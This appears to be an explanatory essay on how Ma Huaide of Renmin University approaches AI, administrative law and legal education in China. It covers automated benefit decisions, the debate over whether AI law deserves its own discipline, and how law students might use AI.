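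She already has some protection. China's social assistance rules have required written reasons for a refusal since 2014, and she can sue over the allowance. The Personal Information Protection Law may also entitle her to an explanation of an automated decision. But the Penalty Law's rules on notice and objections don't apply, because refusing a benefit is not a penalty. The ministry rules on generative AI don't apply either, because they cover services offered to the public, and this is an internal screening tool.

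An AI law that bound only companies would leave a large gap, because it would not bind the office that uses the system. The developer could test its system properly and disclose that vehicle records are sometimes misleading, and the office could still treat every warning from the system as final. The widow would then have no money, even though the company had met its duties. An administrative code would address this by making the office responsible for its decision.

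A code alone could fail for a different reason. The office might have to explain the refusal but be unable to, because the supplier treats the system's workings as a trade secret. The office could demand the information in its contract, but a small county may not know what to ask for. An AI law could require every supplier to provide that information.

The two laws would overlap somewhat. If an AI law covers public bodies, as the scholars' draft does, the office would probably count as a user of the system and have duties under both statutes. This could be useful if the AI law passes first, which now looks likely. But lawmakers should not give the office only the duties of an ordinary business user, because the widow cannot apply to another office the way a customer can leave a shop that uses poor software.

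China therefore has good reason to pass both, but the widow need not wait for a complete code. In 2018, Ma and Kong asked for a shorter statute on administrative procedure, which Li Longxian's plan also allows for. It could give her notice, reasons and a chance to respond while scholars continue to argue about how to organise the rest of administrative law.

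## How does he think universities should respond to AI?

Ma wants universities to use AI throughout the humanities and social sciences, and he wants those fields to contribute to AI in return. His statements since moving to Renmin are much more specific about using AI than about what those fields would contribute. They concern scholarship in general, and it is unclear whether he would make AI law a separate field of study.

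### AI and the humanities

On 27 November 2026, Ma spoke at a forum of university presidents run by People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper. Nearly 100 universities sent people, and Ministry of Education officials gave speeches, according to *人民网2026大学校长论坛在京举办* (Sun Jing and Li Yihuan, 2026). Sun Jing's report was headlined with a call for AI and the humanities and social sciences to "empower" each other.

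The general idea was already policy. China's education plan for 2026–2030 calls for more work on the "new liberal arts" (新文科), a programme that combines the humanities and social sciences with other disciplines, according to Guangming Daily's *人工智能时代，新文科何以重构知识生态* (2026). Renmin was also working on it before Ma became president. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in early November 2025, it presented "AI+" projects linking AI with social science and national governance, according to Renmin University of China's *RUC releases series of achievements on "AI+" at WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2025).

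Ma gave more detail in *加快构建中国哲学社会科学自主知识体系*, a June 2026 article he wrote with Zhang Donggang, Renmin University's Party secretary. They discuss China's "autonomous knowledge system", an official project to develop concepts and theories from Chinese experience and depend less on foreign ones. The project covers "philosophy and social sciences", which in Chinese policy includes law.

Zhang and Ma call for combining AI deeply with these fields. They want universities to use national social science laboratories and look for research methods suited to a digital age. They would organise research around major problems, remove barriers between disciplines, and build national platforms for joint work. Their suggested subjects include the digital economy and national security. They also admit that Chinese scholarship does not yet combine disciplines widely or deeply enough.

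They name no particular method in their passage on AI, but a legal researcher could, for example, have a language model sort thousands of judgments on administrative fines, then check by hand how often courts cancelled a fine because the agency had ignored an objection. This would also answer Ma and Li Ce's 2022 request for more study of real cases. Such research depends on access to judgments, though, and Chinese courts put far fewer of them online in 2023 than in 2020.

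The article's most practical proposal is to change how universities judge scholars. Zhang and Ma want less reliance on crude measures such as counts of papers and titles, more tolerance of failure, and better support for long projects across disciplines. A young administrative lawyer might spend three years learning how a benefits office's screening software works. She would publish little in that time, and a law faculty might not value the technical half of her work. She would have good reason to choose another subject unless universities change how they promote people.

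It is hard to tell which of these ideas are Ma's. Zhang is the first author, and three weeks earlier he had published his own article on AI and Chinese scholarship. *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026) opens by describing AI as spreading through society with "unprecedented breadth and depth". Ma used very similar words in December. Either man could have written the passage on AI, and both were probably drawing on official language.

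### What the humanities could offer AI

Ma came closest to describing the other direction at Renmin's graduation ceremony on 4 July 2026. According to Zeng Yue (2026) in *中国人民大学举办2026年毕业典礼*, he told graduates that they needed to be able to use new technology and meet new challenges, but that keeping a humanistic spirit and putting people first was even more important. He does not name AI in the published summary, and his advice had to be general because it was addressed to more than 8,000 graduates in every subject.

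Renmin has tried to make the exchange more concrete through a series of public dialogues on science, philosophy and art. Jiao Yixuan (2026) described the second session in *中国人民大学举行“科学、哲学与艺术：科技与人文协同之道”对话会*. A digital copy of the actor Feng Yuanzheng performed a monologue on screen, reproducing his face, voice and timing. Feng, who has used AI to help write scripts, said the AI produced tidy material but was weak at finding a story's deeper meaning. The head of a robotics company said robots still could not offer much emotional support. The university began the series in September 2025, before Ma arrived, and he is not among the speakers Jiao quotes.

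Lawyers could offer AI developers more specific help than a humanistic outlook. For example, they could tell the maker of benefits software which records an office needs to justify a refusal. This would fit Ma's general idea and draw on administrative law, the subject he knows best.

His most recent remarks were about the economy. He spoke on 5 December 2026 at a forum that Renmin hosted with Shanghai University of Finance and Economics on how AI can support "high-quality development", the official term for growth that relies more on innovation. Ma said that AI was changing how people produce, govern and live, according to Beijing Daily (2026) in *聚焦人工智能赋能高质量发展，第三届“京沪论坛”在中国人民大学举办*. He hoped that the forum would encourage original research, make better use of talent, and put more research results into production. An afternoon session covered AI in city government, to which his work on notice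 and hearings would have been relevant. The newspaper's summary of his speech mentions no legal safeguards, but a summary of a welcoming speech could easily leave them out.

### Who decides what a law school can teach?

A Chinese university needs the state's permission to award degrees in a "first-level discipline" such as law. The State Council's Academic Degrees Committee and the Ministry of Education keep an official catalogue of graduate disciplines, and the 2022 edition sorts them into 14 broad categories. National evaluations also compare universities by first-level discipline, which gives universities a strong reason to organise departments and hire staff by discipline too.

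Below that level, a university that can already award graduate degrees in law may set up its own disciplines, known as second-level disciplines, and admit master's and doctoral students to them. Data law is one example. AI law can therefore grow as a specialism without changing the national catalogue, but only the state could make it a first-level discipline with its own authorisations and evaluations.

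The ministry controls undergraduate law more closely. A university needs the ministry's approval to open a law degree, and a national teaching standard sets the core courses. The 2021 version requires every law student to study administrative law. It doesn't require a course on AI, though a law school can offer one.

Ma has served on two expert bodies that advise on these matters. The national discipline panel for law reviews universities' applications to award degrees and advises on degree requirements and changes to the catalogue. He could use that role to argue for or against a new discipline. The teaching steering committee advises the ministry on undergraduate courses and standards, and there he could argue for new content in existing courses. Officials make the final decisions in both cases.

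The second route may matter more because administrative law is compulsory. A few classes on automated decisions in that course would reach every future judge, official and lawyer who takes a law degree, not only those who choose an elective on AI law. Students would also learn the subject alongside the rules on penalties and hearings that it depends on.

New fields of law already have strong political support. In February 2023, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on legal education that called for faster development of several emerging subjects, including digital law and science and technology law. A law school that opens an institute in one of these subjects is following national policy.

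While Ma was its president, CUPL had an institute for data law and employed Zhang Linghan, who led the scholars' draft. But a president oversees many institutes, so we can't infer from this one whether he thinks data law has its own principles or is simply a useful way to organise teaching.

### Does AI law need a field of its own?

Liu Yanhong, a criminal law professor then at Southeast University, attacked the fashion for AI law research in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019). She wrote that the number of criminal law papers on AI had risen sharply from 2017, after the government issued a national AI development plan. In her view, many of these papers simply joined the words "AI" and "law" and treated ordinary legal problems as new ones.

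One of Liu's examples is a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015. Legal scholars used the case to ask whether AI could be legally responsible for harm. Liu replied that the robot was an ordinary automated machine, and that the death raised the same questions as any other industrial accident. By the scholars' reasoning, AI law would also cover an injury caused by a tractor. She was more scathing about a paper that treated stealing money from a cash machine with someone else's card as an AI crime. China had installed its first cash machine in 1987, and lawyers had been discussing such thefts for years.

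Liu also thought scholars had invented problems. When Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017, some asked whether taking it apart would be murder. Liu called the citizenship a publicity stunt. She also argued that deleting a program's data cannot work as a criminal punishment, because the program feels no pain and repair shops delete data every day when no one has been accused of a crime.

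She concluded that AI had not challenged the basic theory of law, and that lawyers had to work out how to apply existing knowledge in new settings, for instance how a new technology changes the care its developers and users must take.

The example of the driver fined for crossing a line to let an ambulance pass supports much of this. The roadside camera is automated in Liu's sense, because it repeats a fixed process without making choices. Administrative lawyers can identify what is wrong with the fine using existing rules, and calling the camera "AI" doesn't help them do so.

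Her argument is weaker for systems that learn. Administrative law reviews individual decisions and general rules separately, so it has difficulty with the overlap Tang Anran described between them. Lawyers also have to understand roughly how such systems work to see the problem. This is still a question for administrative law, but administrative lawyers would probably answer it better with help from computer scientists.

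Some of Liu's factual assumptions are also out of date. In 2019, she described AI in the courts as little more than a convenience for tasks such as transcribing speech and searching for cases, and said that autonomous AI was too distant to be worth planning for. AI agents can now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so questions about who authorised an action and who is liable for it are much harder to dismiss. In 2023, Liu herself published an article on the legal risks of generative AI, using ChatGPT as her example.

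Ma's 2022 review with Li Ce calls for real cases and established theory, which partly answers her objection. By that standard, a new field is worth having if it produces answers that existing fields can use. The June 2026 article is more enthusiastic about new areas of research, as one would expect from the two leaders of a university that wants to build them. But it still proposes organising joint work around important problems, which Liu could accept if the problems were real.

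### The new school in Beijing

On 7 November 2026, the University of Science and Technology Beijing launched a school of science and technology law. Science and Technology Daily (2026), in *科技越跑越快 法治如何接棒*, called it China's first institution for teaching and research in the subject. Whether it was the first depends on how one defines the subject, since Southwest University of Political Science and Law opened a school of AI law in 2017, the year Liu's boom began.

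The school has a clear advantage over an institute in a specialist law university because its staff will work near engineers. A law student there could watch a team test a system and ask why it makes a particular mistake. The risk is that students learn a lot about current technology and too little about contracts, evidence or administrative procedure. Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a graduate who cannot draft an appeal can do little to help a driver who has been wrongly fined.

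It is too early to judge the school by its results. A good early sign would be research that changes how lawyers in older fields handle a problem, such as a workable test for when an agency's software needs new legal authority. If its staff mostly publish papers calling for regulation of the latest product, Liu's complaint will apply to them too.

### What should law students learn?

Other university presidents have spoken more directly than Ma about the effect of AI on students. At ceremonies for new students in September 2026, Peking University president Gao Song warned that relying on machine-made answers could make thinking lazy, and Fudan University president Jin Li said that misusing AI could weaken the basic ability to learn. Zhang Gailun (2026) reported both speeches in *高校校长为何集体忧虑AI*.

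Zhang Gailun also spoke to two teachers at Renmin. Guo Yingjian worries about "empty teaching", in which students hand in work and teachers mark it but nobody learns anything. He wants every assignment to state where students may use AI, what they must do alone, and what they must disclose. Yang Qiguang, who teaches journalism, has AI write the first draft of a commentary and asks students to find its faults and improve it.

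Yang's exercise would work well in a law school. A teacher could give students an AI-written decision that fines the driver, cites the right article of the Penalty Law and sounds confident, but doesn't address the point about the ambulance. To correct it, students would have to know that the police must consider the driver's explanation, and notice that nobody had. Ma gave Renmin's graduates similar advice in July, when he told them to listen to people and use what they had learned to solve those people's practical problems.
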